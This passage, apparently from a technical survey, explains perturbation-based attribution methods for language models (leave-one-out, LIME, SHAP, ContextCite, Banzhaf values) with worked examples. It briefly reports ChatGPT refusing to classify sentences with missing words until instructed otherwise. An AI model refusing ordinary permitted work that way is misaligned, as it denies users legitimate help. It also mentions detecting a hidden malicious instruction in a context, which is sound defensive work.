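The table's scores for individual tokens partly solve this problem. "To Oslo" has no effect on the token "In" and an effect of 3.81 on "Oslo", while "Answer briefly." has an effect of 2.30 on "In" and none on "Oslo". Someone who only cares about the city can look at the scores for "Oslo" alone. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the token scores add up to the score for the whole answer, and computing them requires no extra runs of the model. However, the number of scores grows quickly. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* counts 48 for a question of eight tokens and an answer of six.

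*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Captum, an open-source library from Meta AI, applies these methods to generated text. The user supplies a prompt and, optionally, a target text. Without a target, Captum uses the model's most likely answer. For each perturbed prompt, it sums the log-probabilities of the target's tokens and passes the total to leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP or a sampling estimate of Shapley values. The user can group tokens that belong together, such as a city and its state, and can replace parts of the prompt instead of deleting them.

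In their example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the target lists golf, hiking and cooking as his interests. "Palm Coast" has a Shapley value of 1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking. "Dave" has 0.47 for golf and −0.45 for cooking, which the researchers see as a possible sign of gender bias. The method replaces "Dave" with other names, so its scores are relative to those names. Because the answer is fixed, the probability of "cooking" is computed with "golf" and "hiking" already in the context, so the −0.45 applies to cooking as the third interest of someone who plays golf and hikes.

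The SHAP software library also uses teacher forcing, but measures log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of log-probabilities. On this scale, "to Oslo" scores 6.09 for the token "Oslo" rather than 3.81. The difference is large because log odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, while the log-probability approaches 0. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* applies this method to a model that summarizes news articles, using the Partition explainer, or PartitionSHAP. This explainer arranges the input tokens in a hierarchy so that it can remove whole groups before single tokens. Each input token gets a separate score for each token of the summary.

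A user can also choose the output sentence to explain, even if the model never wrote it. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* takes the sentence "They love their vodka!" and tests which nationality in the preceding sentence makes the token "vodka" more likely. This is a convenient way to look for stereotypes, but a nationality can raise the probability of "vodka" considerably and still leave it too low for the model to write the word.

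*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) also computes a separate set of scores for each output token, but it replaces input tokens instead of deleting them. It repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the input tokens with RoBERTa's predictions and raises the scores of the replaced tokens if the output token becomes less likely. It stops once the output token stays among the model's top three candidates with the lowest-scoring 70% of the input replaced. Zhao and Shan found it more faithful than seven other methods, including LIME, on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

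### Why this token rather than that one

The input helps determine many properties of even a single token. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation, here based on gradients, tends to score "from" highest because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That is correct, but it doesn't explain why the verb is "barking".

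They therefore ask why the model chose one token rather than another, which they call the foil. If r is the chosen token and s the foil, the leave-one-out score becomes

a(i) = [log p(r | x) − log p(s | x)] − [log p(r | x without i) − log p(s | x without i)]

Logits can replace log-probabilities when comparing two tokens, because both tokens have the same softmax denominator, which cancels out. When the explanation compares "barking" with the foil "crying", the word "dog" is important because dogs bark more often than they cry, whereas "stop" is important when the foil is "walking", because people usually want to stop barking rather than walking.

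A contrast can also remove the effect of wording. Suppose the foil in the example about Mia is "In Lyon", and the probability of "Lyon" after "In" is 0.05 with the full prompt, 0.80 without "to Oslo" and 0.05 without "Answer briefly." The score of "to Oslo" rises to 6.58. The score of "Answer briefly." falls to zero, because removing it makes "In Oslo" and "In Lyon" less likely by the same factor.

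Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and guessed which of two words GPT-2 had ranked as more likely. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary leave-one-out and 64.6% with the contrastive version. They called 64.9% of the contrastive explanations useful, compared with 46.5% of the ordinary ones, but their accuracy was only 1.5 points higher with the contrastive ones. This improvement came from cases where GPT-2 had ranked the wrong word higher. Where it had ranked the right word higher, accuracy fell from 79% to 77%.

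### Long contexts

Language models often receive whole documents or search results along with a question. The parts to score are then usually sentences or paragraphs, and there may be hundreds of them.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) adapt LIME to generated answers. They make a few dozen random copies of the input text, removing each sentence with a probability of one half, and calculate the probability of the fixed answer for each copy. They then use lasso to fit a linear model to the log odds of the answer, and its coefficients are the attribution scores. Unlike LIME, the method gives every copy the same weight, however much of the text is missing.

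In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least one copy per coefficient, but lasso can work with fewer because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of d sentences matter, the number of copies needed grows roughly with k × log(d), so doubling the document's length adds few copies.

The researchers tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, using two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients. In another test, they hid a malicious instruction in the context, and ContextCite ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

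They also describe where the method can fail. Suppose two sentences contain the same fact, and the log odds of the answer are 4 if at least one of them is present and −4 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero. A linear fit to the four possible copies identifies both, giving each a score of 4, but it also predicts that removing just one lowers the log odds by 4, when they actually stay the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting a few random copies aside to check the linear model's predictions.

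A second failure comes from holding the answer fixed while removing parts of the context. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", it can predict the age from the year of birth in its own answer. Removing the source sentence from the context then hardly changes the probability of "34", so the source gets a low score for a statement that ultimately depends on it. The same can happen when a model samples reasoning before its answer.

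ContextCite takes 32 extra runs of the model for each response, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that one has to fit a new linear model for every example. Liu and colleagues instead make leave-one-out itself cheaper by combining several shortcuts:

- Two prompts that begin with the same text lead to the same internal calculations for that text, so the method stores and reuses them. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times faster.
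- The method first removes whole paragraphs, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the score of a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentence scores.
- A smaller model from the same family calculates the probabilities of the large model's answer. The scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and a 1-billion-parameter version still reached 0.88.

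Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out over 300 times faster, so explaining an answer could take a thirtieth as long as generating it. The small model needs only the text of the large model's answer, so in principle the last shortcut would also work for a large model that returns no probabilities. But the tests paired only models from the same family, and few closed models have a small open model in their family.

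Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT matches ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. However, they measure accuracy by agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite doesn't try to estimate. ContextCite estimates how much a sentence adds when about half the others are missing. The two quantities can differ greatly, as in the example of two sentences with the same fact, so the choice of method depends on which quantity the user wants.

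### Marginalizing and sketching

Two papers from 2026 change how the scores are calculated. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the position of a removed token but treat the token itself as unknown. Their score is

A(i) = log [p(R | x) / p(R | x with token i unknown)]

The denominator averages the probability of the answer over every token v that could stand in position i, each weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. Input marginalization does the same for classifiers, with BERT supplying the weights. Here the weights come from the language model under study. It only predicts from left to right, so Bayes' rule has to bring in the text that follows:

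weight of v = p(v | text before) × p(text after | text before, v), divided by the sum of this product over all tokens

A negative score means that the answer would be more likely, on average, with another token in that position. In one case, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a confused answer to a question about the Cassini space probe. The prompt labelled its background text "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. The model would have favoured the ending of "Sentence", and when the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became coherent. One might use the scores this way to repair a prompt, but the study covers only seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The exact average also takes a lot of computation, because it runs over the whole vocabulary for every token in the prompt.

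*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all leave-one-out scores together. It gives each token a variable that gradually hides the token from the model's attention as it moves from 0 to 1. The measured output changes smoothly with these variables, and backpropagation gives its slope with respect to all of them at once. The slope alone may poorly predict the effect of hiding a token completely, so the algorithm also estimates the curvature and higher-order terms by changing many variables together in random directions.

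If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition the researchers call stability, reaching an error of about ε takes a number of evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε. This expression doesn't include the prompt's length, so for ε = 0.01 it comes to about 215 times an unspecified constant, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand. The researchers also prove that no algorithm of this type can do fundamentally better. The guarantee depends on stability, which they checked on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The method also requires derivatives from inside the model, so access to log-probabilities alone isn't enough.

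### What the model already knows

A part may score low because it is irrelevant, or because the model learned the same information in training and does not need the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention this as a source of confusion, and Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) test it directly in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They fine-tuned models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and assembled 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from texts the fine-tuned models had never seen.

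One study compared ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods on models before and after fine-tuning. With Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the rankings of the same passages before and after fine-tuning was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The study also tested whether the scores could show which passages the model had already learned, and concluded that they can't.

Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned its content. This criticism is too strong if the score is only meant to predict the effect of removing the passage. A fine-tuned model that can answer without the passage depends on it less, and a change in ranking may reflect that accurately. The criticism does apply when people use the scores to decide which documents support an answer, since a low score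 could lead them to discard good evidence.

### Which interfaces return the necessary probabilities

Fixed-answer scoring requires the log-probability of a text the user chooses, which is hard to get from many commercial services. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-5 and Claude return no log-probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the most likely tokens. A newer model may therefore offer less access than an older one from the same provider, as GPT-5 does compared with GPT-4.

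Log-probabilities for newly generated tokens aren't enough on their own to score the original answer, because the model may generate something else after a perturbation. OpenAI once offered an option called echo, which returned the user's text along with the output. Combined with log-probabilities, it let users score a fixed answer in one call. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) notes that OpenAI stopped allowing this combination in 2023.

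If a service lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer, the user can find the probability of an answer such as "In Oslo" one token at a time. The user sends the perturbed prompt and looks up the probability of "In" in the list of likely first tokens, then sends the prompt again with "In" as the start of the answer and looks up "Oslo". This is slower because each perturbation takes one call per answer token instead of a single call.

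A perturbation that matters can also push the original token off the list of likely tokens. Suppose that without "to Oslo" the last listed token has a probability of 0.03, so "Oslo", at 0.02, is missing. Substituting the last listed value, as Chauvin and colleagues do, gives "to Oslo" a score of 3.40 instead of 3.81. This value is an upper limit on the missing token's probability, so it makes the leave-one-out scores of the most important parts of the prompt too low. Two parts that both push the token off the list may get similar scores even if one matters far more. A contrastive score can be too high or too low, depending on whether the chosen token or the foil is missing and for which of the two prompts. Random perturbations that remove half the context, as in ContextCite, are likely to cause this problem more often than leave-one-out, because they remove more of the context that supports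 the original answer.

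## What goes wrong when the model returns only a label or a rounded number?

Suppose the three-word classifier from the earlier example now returns a label instead of its probability. The label is "positive" if the probability is at least 0.5 and "negative" otherwise. We count "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0 so that we can subtract one output from another. The last column of the table shows a stricter version that returns "positive" only if the probability is at least 0.9.

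| Text | p(positive) | Label at 0.5 | Label at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, moving, slow | 0.953 | positive | positive |
| without "great" | 0.622 | positive | negative |
| without "moving" | 0.731 | positive | negative |
| without "slow" | 0.971 | positive | positive |
| without "great" and "moving" | 0.182 | negative | negative |

At a threshold of 0.5, the label stays "positive" whichever single word we remove. Leave-one-out therefore gives all three words a score of 0, whereas using the probabilities gave 0.330, 0.222 and −0.018. But "great" and "moving" do matter, because removing both changes the label. Either word is enough to keep the label positive, so removing one at a time never shows an effect.

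At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier assigns the label only when both words are present. Removing either word changes the label, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although removing every word changes the output by only 1, because leave-one-out gives each word full credit for their joint effect.

The words and probabilities are the same in both columns, so only the threshold changed the score of "great" from 0 to 1. The sum inside the sigmoid is 3.0 for the full text, and a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of 0. At that threshold, removing a single word changes the label only if the word contributes more than 3.0, and "great" contributes 2.5. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a sum of about 2.2, so at that threshold a contribution of more than 0.8 is enough. When the model classifies a text with high confidence, the sum is far from the threshold, so every word tends to score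 0, even if some words contribute a lot.

With labels coded as 0 and 1, removing a single word gives it a score of 0 or 1 if the full text has the label 1, and 0 or −1 if it has the label 0. "Slow" had a negative score when we used probabilities, but now it scores 0, because removing it can't raise a label that is already 1. The same is true of any word that counts against the model's answer. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* adds that the results are especially rough for an answer other than the one the model gave, since a removal has no visible effect unless it makes that answer the model's top choice.

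Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such dependencies with logical formulas. They study groups of cooperating language models, but the notation also works for words. The label at 0.5 is "great OR moving", and the label at 0.9 is "great AND moving". A more complicated label can be written as a list of the smallest word sets that are each enough for the answer, joined by OR. As long as extra words can't undo the answer, a word scores 1 only if it belongs to every set on the list, and 0 otherwise.

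### How often one removal changes the label

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, measured how often removing one word changes the label. They used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), where sentences average 19 words. They ranked the words in each sentence by leave-one-out scores computed from the model's probabilities. Removing the top-ranked word changed the label in 26.4% of sentences.

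The top-ranked word is the one whose removal lowers the probability most, so if removing it doesn't change the label, removing any other single word wouldn't either. If this model returned only labels, every word in the remaining 73.6% of sentences would therefore score 0. Those reviews would have no explanation, even though the model is an ordinary encoder classifier that responds gradually to missing words.

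*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes the same weakness in tests that insert one word at a time instead of removing words. If a text already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, adding a second reason of equal importance hardly changes the output.

### What LIME does with labels

LIME removes several words at once, so it can detect redundancy, but the software expects probabilities. According to its documentation, the text explainer needs a function that takes a list of texts and returns one probability per class for each text. In Python libraries this function is usually named `predict_proba`, while `predict` returns only labels. Lightrun's *Getting LIME does not currently support classifier models without scores for LinearSVC* reproduces a user's report that passing `predict` to LIME's explainer for tabular data stopped the program with an error about missing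 probability scores.

A user can get around this by converting each label to a pair of numbers, (0, 1) for "positive" and (1, 0) for "negative". These pairs have the format of probabilities, so the regression can run. In the three-word example, with a threshold of 0.5 and the same settings as before (σ = 0.25, each subset used once), the scores change as follows.

| Input to LIME | great | moving | slow |
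|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.343 | 0.236 | −0.031 |
| Labels as 0 and 1 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.019 |

LIME finds the two words that leave-one-out missed, but it can no longer show that "great" is stronger than "moving". It also gives "slow" a small positive score, although the word counts against the label. The result depends almost entirely on one copy, the text reduced to "slow". That copy has a weight of only 0.06, and it is the only one with a negative label apart from the empty text, whose weight is practically zero.

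LIME normally uses a random sample of copies. If the model gives them all the same label as the original, every score is 0. Averaging over many copies with more words missing makes this less likely but takes more model calls.

### A stated confidence instead of a probability

With text-only access, one can ask a language model for its confidence and use that number as f(x). Huang and colleagues tried this in 2023 with ChatGPT at temperature 0, on 100 random sentences from SST. They asked for a class (1 for positive, 0 for negative), a confidence between 0 and 1, and an importance score for every word. In one prompt they asked for the word scores first, and in another they asked for the class and confidence first. Without further guidance, ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify sentences with missing words, so both prompts included an instruction to do its best even if a sentence made no sense.

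One study compared ChatGPT's own word scores with leave-one-out and LIME scores computed from the confidence ChatGPT stated. Each perturbed sentence went into the same full prompt, including the request for word scores, because changing the prompt would in effect have created a different model. Requesting the word scores lowered accuracy from 92% with no explanation to 88% when the class came first and 85% when the scores came first.

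Leave-one-out gave a score of exactly 0 to 82.6% of words with the scores-first prompt and 54.5% with the class-first prompt. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, so about three words per sentence had a non-zero score with the scores-first prompt and about eight with the class-first prompt.

In one example, the researchers removed the words of a positive review one after another:

| Removed at this step | Text left | Stated confidence |
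|---|---|---|
| nothing | One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever. | 0.90 |
| ever | One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies. | 0.90 |
| greatest | One of the family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies. | 0.80 |
| family-oriented | One of the, fantasy-adventure movies. | 0.80 |
| fantasy-adventure | One of the, movies. | 0.80 |
| One | of the, movies. | 0.50 |
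| the full stop | of the, movies | 0.50 |
| movies | of the, | 0.50 |
| of | the, | 0.50 |
| the | , | 0.50 |

The confidence takes only three values over ten steps. Removing "greatest" lowers it by 0.10 and removing "One" lowers it by 0.30, although "greatest" is the only word of clear praise.

Such steps also make it hard to tell good explanations from bad ones. The next table compares the results for ChatGPT with those Zhou and Shah obtained for RoBERTa. Comprehensiveness is averaged over every possible number of words removed, and sufficiency over every possible number kept. The rank correlation compares the words' scores with the change in f when each word is removed alone.

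| Model | Explanation | Flip rate | Flip fraction | Rank correlation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, word scores first | Leave-one-out | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| | LIME | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| | ChatGPT's own | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT, class first | Leave-one-out | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| | LIME | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
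| | ChatGPT's own | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa | Leave-one-out | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| | LIME | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| | Random scores | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

No method is clearly best on ChatGPT. Leave-one-out has the highest flip rate, LIME has the best sufficiency, and ChatGPT's own scores have the best or joint best comprehensiveness. Most of the gaps are small, and with 100 sentences the difference between 0.18 and 0.16 is only two sentences. The comparison also has no random baseline, so it doesn't show whether any of the three methods was better than chance. Despite their similar results, the methods differed strongly in which words they rated as important.

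Removing the top-ranked word changed ChatGPT's label in 7% to 18% of sentences, compared with about 26% for RoBERTa. Zhou and Shah left out sentences with middling sentiment when they tested RoBERTa, while Huang and colleagues split the scale in the middle for ChatGPT. That should have made ChatGPT's labels easier to change, so the true gap may be larger. However, Huang and colleagues don't explain how they converted a confidence in class 0 (negative). A review rated negative with a confidence of 0.7 could count as 0.7 or as 0.3 on a scale from negative to positive, and the flip rate depends on which they used.

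Leave-one-out should have a rank correlation of 1, because it is being compared with itself, but the reported values are near zero. Huang and colleagues attribute this to ties, which they broke at random. Ties must account for part of the drop, but probably not all of it. If three words in an 18-word sentence had non-zero scores and the other fifteen were tied at 0, the correlation would still average about 0.4. Perhaps all the words in many sentences had the same score, or repeated calls returned different confidences.

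LIME needed by far the most calls to the model. The software makes 5,000 copies of each text by default, which was too many for a commercial interface, so the researchers used ten per token, or 183 per sentence on average. Each explanation still took about 20 minutes. Leave-one-out needs about 19 calls for a sentence of the same length, and ChatGPT's own scores need no extra calls because they come with the answer.

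### Why so many scores are zero

A zero can mean that the model rounded its number, that it guessed the missing word, or that the word made no difference. These causes require different remedies, and the experiment doesn't fully separate them.

Rounding can hide an effect smaller than one step, or exaggerate it, as when 0.849 and 0.851 become 0.8 and 0.9. It does little harm in the three-word example, where rounding every probability to one decimal place gives scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0. In an 18-word sentence, most words have much smaller effects, and rounding would hide many of those effects.

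Newer models still round their confidence scores. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases. The study didn't remove words from the questions, but leave-one-out would have few changes in confidence to measure if a model gives the same number for most answers.

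Asking for more decimal places is unlikely to help. When Huang and colleagues showed ChatGPT examples of word scores with three decimals, its own scores looked more precise but still took few distinct values. ChatGPT also tended to copy scores from the examples, giving the word "the" the same value wherever it appeared.

The second possible cause is that ChatGPT can, as Huang and colleagues suggest, infer a missing word and treat its absence as a typing error. In the example above, "One of the, movies." keeps a confidence of 0.80 without any word of praise, perhaps because "One of the" so often comes before "best" or "greatest". The prompt's instruction to ignore whether the sentence makes sense may have encouraged this inference.

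If so, a score of 0 means that the model could do without the word, not that the word was irrelevant. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One test would be to compare deleting "greatest" with replacing it with a neutral word. If the replacement lowered the confidence much more than the deletion did, that would suggest that the model had been restoring the deleted word.

Finally, many zeros are correct. Most words in a review are words like "of" and "the", and no single one of them should change the verdict, so the 82.6% overstates the failure. But one prompt produced far more zeros than the other on the same sentences, so the words alone can't explain the figure.

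Redundancy also produces zeros, because an answer can depend on several words without depending on any one of them. The same experiment provides some evidence that this was often true of ChatGPT's answers. When Huang and colleagues removed the most important words together, about a fifth of the sentence, the label changed much more often. For LIME's ranking, the share of labels that changed rose from 13% to 40% with the scores-first prompt and from 10% to 31% with the class-first prompt.

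Redundancy makes it risky to draw conclusions from a text in which every part scores 0. When a language model receives several passages with a question, Trinh and colleagues attribute the answer to what the model learned in training if no passage has a positive leave-one-out score. Two passages containing the same fact could also produce no positive scores. The log-probabilities that Trinh and colleagues use may still fall slightly when one of those passages is removed, but scores based on labels would be identical in both situations.

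### Is the model at fault, or the method?

Huang and colleagues regard the zeros as a limitation of current explanation methods rather than of ChatGPT. They argue that a person couldn't give a precise number for the effect of removing one word from a twenty-word sentence either, so it makes little sense to demand one from a model whose reasoning resembles a person's.

The argument about redundancy is correct. The RoBERTa results show that removing a single word usually leaves the label unchanged, even in a model that isn't considered human-like. If either of two words is enough to produce the label, the effect of removing just one is correctly measured as 0, so the method has to test several words together.

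The comparison with people is less convincing as a defence of the rounded numbers. A person may be unable to state the effect of one word, but the effect still exists. A researcher could measure it by showing one large group the review with the word and another the review without it, then comparing how many people in each group call it positive. A person's self-report is too coarse to show this effect, and the same may be true of a language model's.

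*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. The spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than the stated confidence does. The models therefore have graded information that is missing from the number they write. Someone with text-only access still loses that information, because they can only read the model's confidence from what it writes.

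Label probabilities can reveal much more than labels, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They applied leave-one-out to BERT, RoBERTa and four Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They then introduced typing errors, deleted or reordered words, or paraphrased the text, and repeated the calculation. On average, each model kept the same label in 96% to 100% of cases, but the word ranked most important changed in 8% to 48%, and the labels alone would have revealed almost none of these changes.

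The rankings changed least in the largest model, Llama 70B, and most in BERT. This could mean that larger models give more stable explanations, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but ties may also have contributed. If several words shared the highest score, the procedure chose the leftmost, so a text in which every word scored 0 would often keep the same "most important" word. The study doesn't report how many scores were 0, so it can't show how gradually large models respond to a single missing word.

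Nobody seems to have repeated the ChatGPT experiment directly on models from 2025 or 2026, and the share of zeros could be quite different today. In August 2026, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* still called attribution under text-only access "largely unexplored". A repeat would be most informative on an open model, where one can compute the scores twice, from the stated confidence and from the label's token probabilities. Words that score 0 only with the stated confidence would show how much information is lost by relying on it.

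## Can hard labels give graded scores if many words are removed at random?

In the three-word example with a threshold of 0.5, removing "great" from the full text leaves the label "positive", but removing it from a copy that has already lost "moving" changes the label. The share of copies in which removing a word changes the label can be any fraction from 0 to 1, so we can get graded scores from hard labels by averaging over many copies.

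"Great" can be removed from four copies, one for each way of keeping or removing the other two words. Removing it changes the label in the two copies without "moving", so "great" scores 1/2. "Moving" also scores 1/2, and "slow" scores 0 because removing it never changes the label. All three words scored 0 under leave-one-out.

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) splits the Shapley value into n levels, according to how many other parts are present. Leave-one-out changes one part of the full input, so it measures only the last level. In the example, "great" adds 1 when it is alone, 1/2 on average when one other word is present, and 0 when both other words are. The Shapley value is the average of the three, 1/2, while leave-one-out gives 0. For a text of 20 words, leave-one-out would measure only one of the 20 levels.

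### The label as a vote

A value function that returns only 0 or 1 is a voting game. The words are the voters, and a group of words wins if the model gives the original label to a text containing only those words. A voter is pivotal if joining turns a losing group into a winning one. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008) gives the two standard measures of a voter's power. The Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all orders in which the voter is pivotal, and the Banzhaf index is the share of all subsets of the other voters. They are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value of the 0/1 function. With v(S) as the label for the words in S, the Banzhaf value is

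β(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) × sum over all subsets S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The Shapley value gives every level the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. The next table compares the two values at three thresholds and for the original probabilities.

| Output | Measure | great | moving | slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Shapley | 0.424 | 0.327 | −0.067 |
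| Probability | Banzhaf | 0.417 | 0.319 | −0.075 |
| Label at 0.5 | both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Label at 0.7 | Shapley | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Label at 0.7 | Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Label at 0.9 | both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the labels identify the two words that matter, but they don't show which matters more or that "slow" has a small negative effect. At 0.7, they show both. The difference between two words' Banzhaf values depends only on copies that contain one word but not the other. If swapping "great" for "moving" never changes the label, the two words get the same score, even though "great" adds 2.5 to the sum inside the sigmoid and "moving" adds 2. At 0.7, "great, slow" is positive and "moving, slow" is negative, so "great" gets a higher score.

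The effect of "slow" disappears for a similar reason. The word lowers the sum by 0.5, so it changes the label only if the sum without it is less than 0.5 above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, no copy has a sum in that range.

A user can't normally move the threshold, but other words in the text can have the same effect. Suppose the review also contains "dull", which lowers the sum by 1.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the Banzhaf values become 5/8 for "great", 3/8 for "moving", −1/8 for "slow" and −3/8 for "dull", which is the correct order. Longer texts have many more subsets, so some subsets are likely to have sums near the threshold and reveal small differences between words. Hard labels are most likely to hide these differences in short texts, or where one or two words decide the label.

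Averaging can't help if every copy gets the same label. A content filter that allows a harmless request will probably allow all its fragments too, in which case every word scores 0. Shapley values must also sum to v(full text) − v(empty text). If the model gives the empty text the same label as the full text, the values sum to zero, so any positive scores must be balanced by negative ones.

### Regression on labels

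With labels coded as 0 and 1, LIME's linear model is what statisticians call a linear probability model, in which the fitted value estimates the probability of a 1. Suppose that we choose masks uniformly, so that every subset of words is equally likely, and give all copies the same weight. The presence of one word then has no correlation with the presence of another, and each coefficient reduces to

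w(i) = share of 1s among copies with word i − share of 1s among copies without it

All four copies with "great" are positive, and so are two of the four without it, so its coefficient is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The coefficient for "slow" is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. These coefficients are the Banzhaf values. Hammer and Holzman proved in 1992 that the best unweighted linear fit to any function on subsets has the Banzhaf values as its coefficients. This also holds for probabilities, so the Banzhaf values for probabilities in the table above match the equally weighted LIME scores given earlier.

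The fitted model for the labels at 0.5 is 0.25 + 0.5 great + 0.5 moving. It predicts 1.25 for the full text, which is impossible for a probability, and 0.25 for a text with neither word, though such a text is always labeled negative. The coefficients are still correct averages, but they can't show how the words combine. The labels at 0.5 follow the rule "great OR moving" and those at 0.9 follow "great AND moving", yet both give the same scores.

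An interaction score for each pair of words can tell these cases apart. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, describe one that averages

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

over all subsets S of the other words. For "great" and "moving" it is −1 at a threshold of 0.5, where the words are redundant, and +1 at 0.9, where each needs the other. One can estimate it by adding a product term for the pair to the regression, but a text of 20 words has 190 pairs.

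LIME's default settings don't produce exact Banzhaf values, because the software neither draws all subsets with equal probability nor weights them equally. It can still identify the words that a simple rule depends on. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), Mardaoui and Garreau analysed a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". The Banzhaf values of the three words are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. In 100 runs of LIME on a review with 35 distinct words, "food" had the highest coefficient, the other two had clearly positive coefficients, and the remaining words had coefficients near zero.

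### An argument from axioms

The averages above are easy to compute from labels, but one could invent many other ways to count label changes. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, ask which measure follows from a few basic requirements. Their inputs are profiles such as a user's age, gender and language, and they assume access only to a classifier's 0/1 decisions. They require three properties:

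- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the label has zero influence.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the features, or the values of a feature, changes nothing.
- **Disjoint union:** if the profiles with one label stay fixed and those with the other label are split into two separate sets, the influence for the whole is the sum of the influences for the two sets.

Only one measure satisfies all three, apart from a constant factor. It goes through every profile in the data, changes feature i to each of its other values, and counts how often the label changes:

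χ(i) = sum over profiles a, and over values b of feature i, of |v(a with i set to b) − v(a)|

In the three-word example, each word is either present or absent, so there are eight profiles. Dividing χ by 8 gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0 again.

The usual derivation of the Shapley value assumes additivity, which requires a feature's influence on the sum of two functions to equal the sum of its influences on each. Datta and colleagues prove that additivity, together with their other two properties, forces every influence to be zero. Any classifier is a sum of functions that are 1 for a single profile and 0 elsewhere, so by additivity a feature's influence on the classifier is the sum of its influences on these functions. Symmetry gives the feature the same influence on each of them. Some of them add up to a classifier that ignores the feature, so by the dummy property that influence must be zero.

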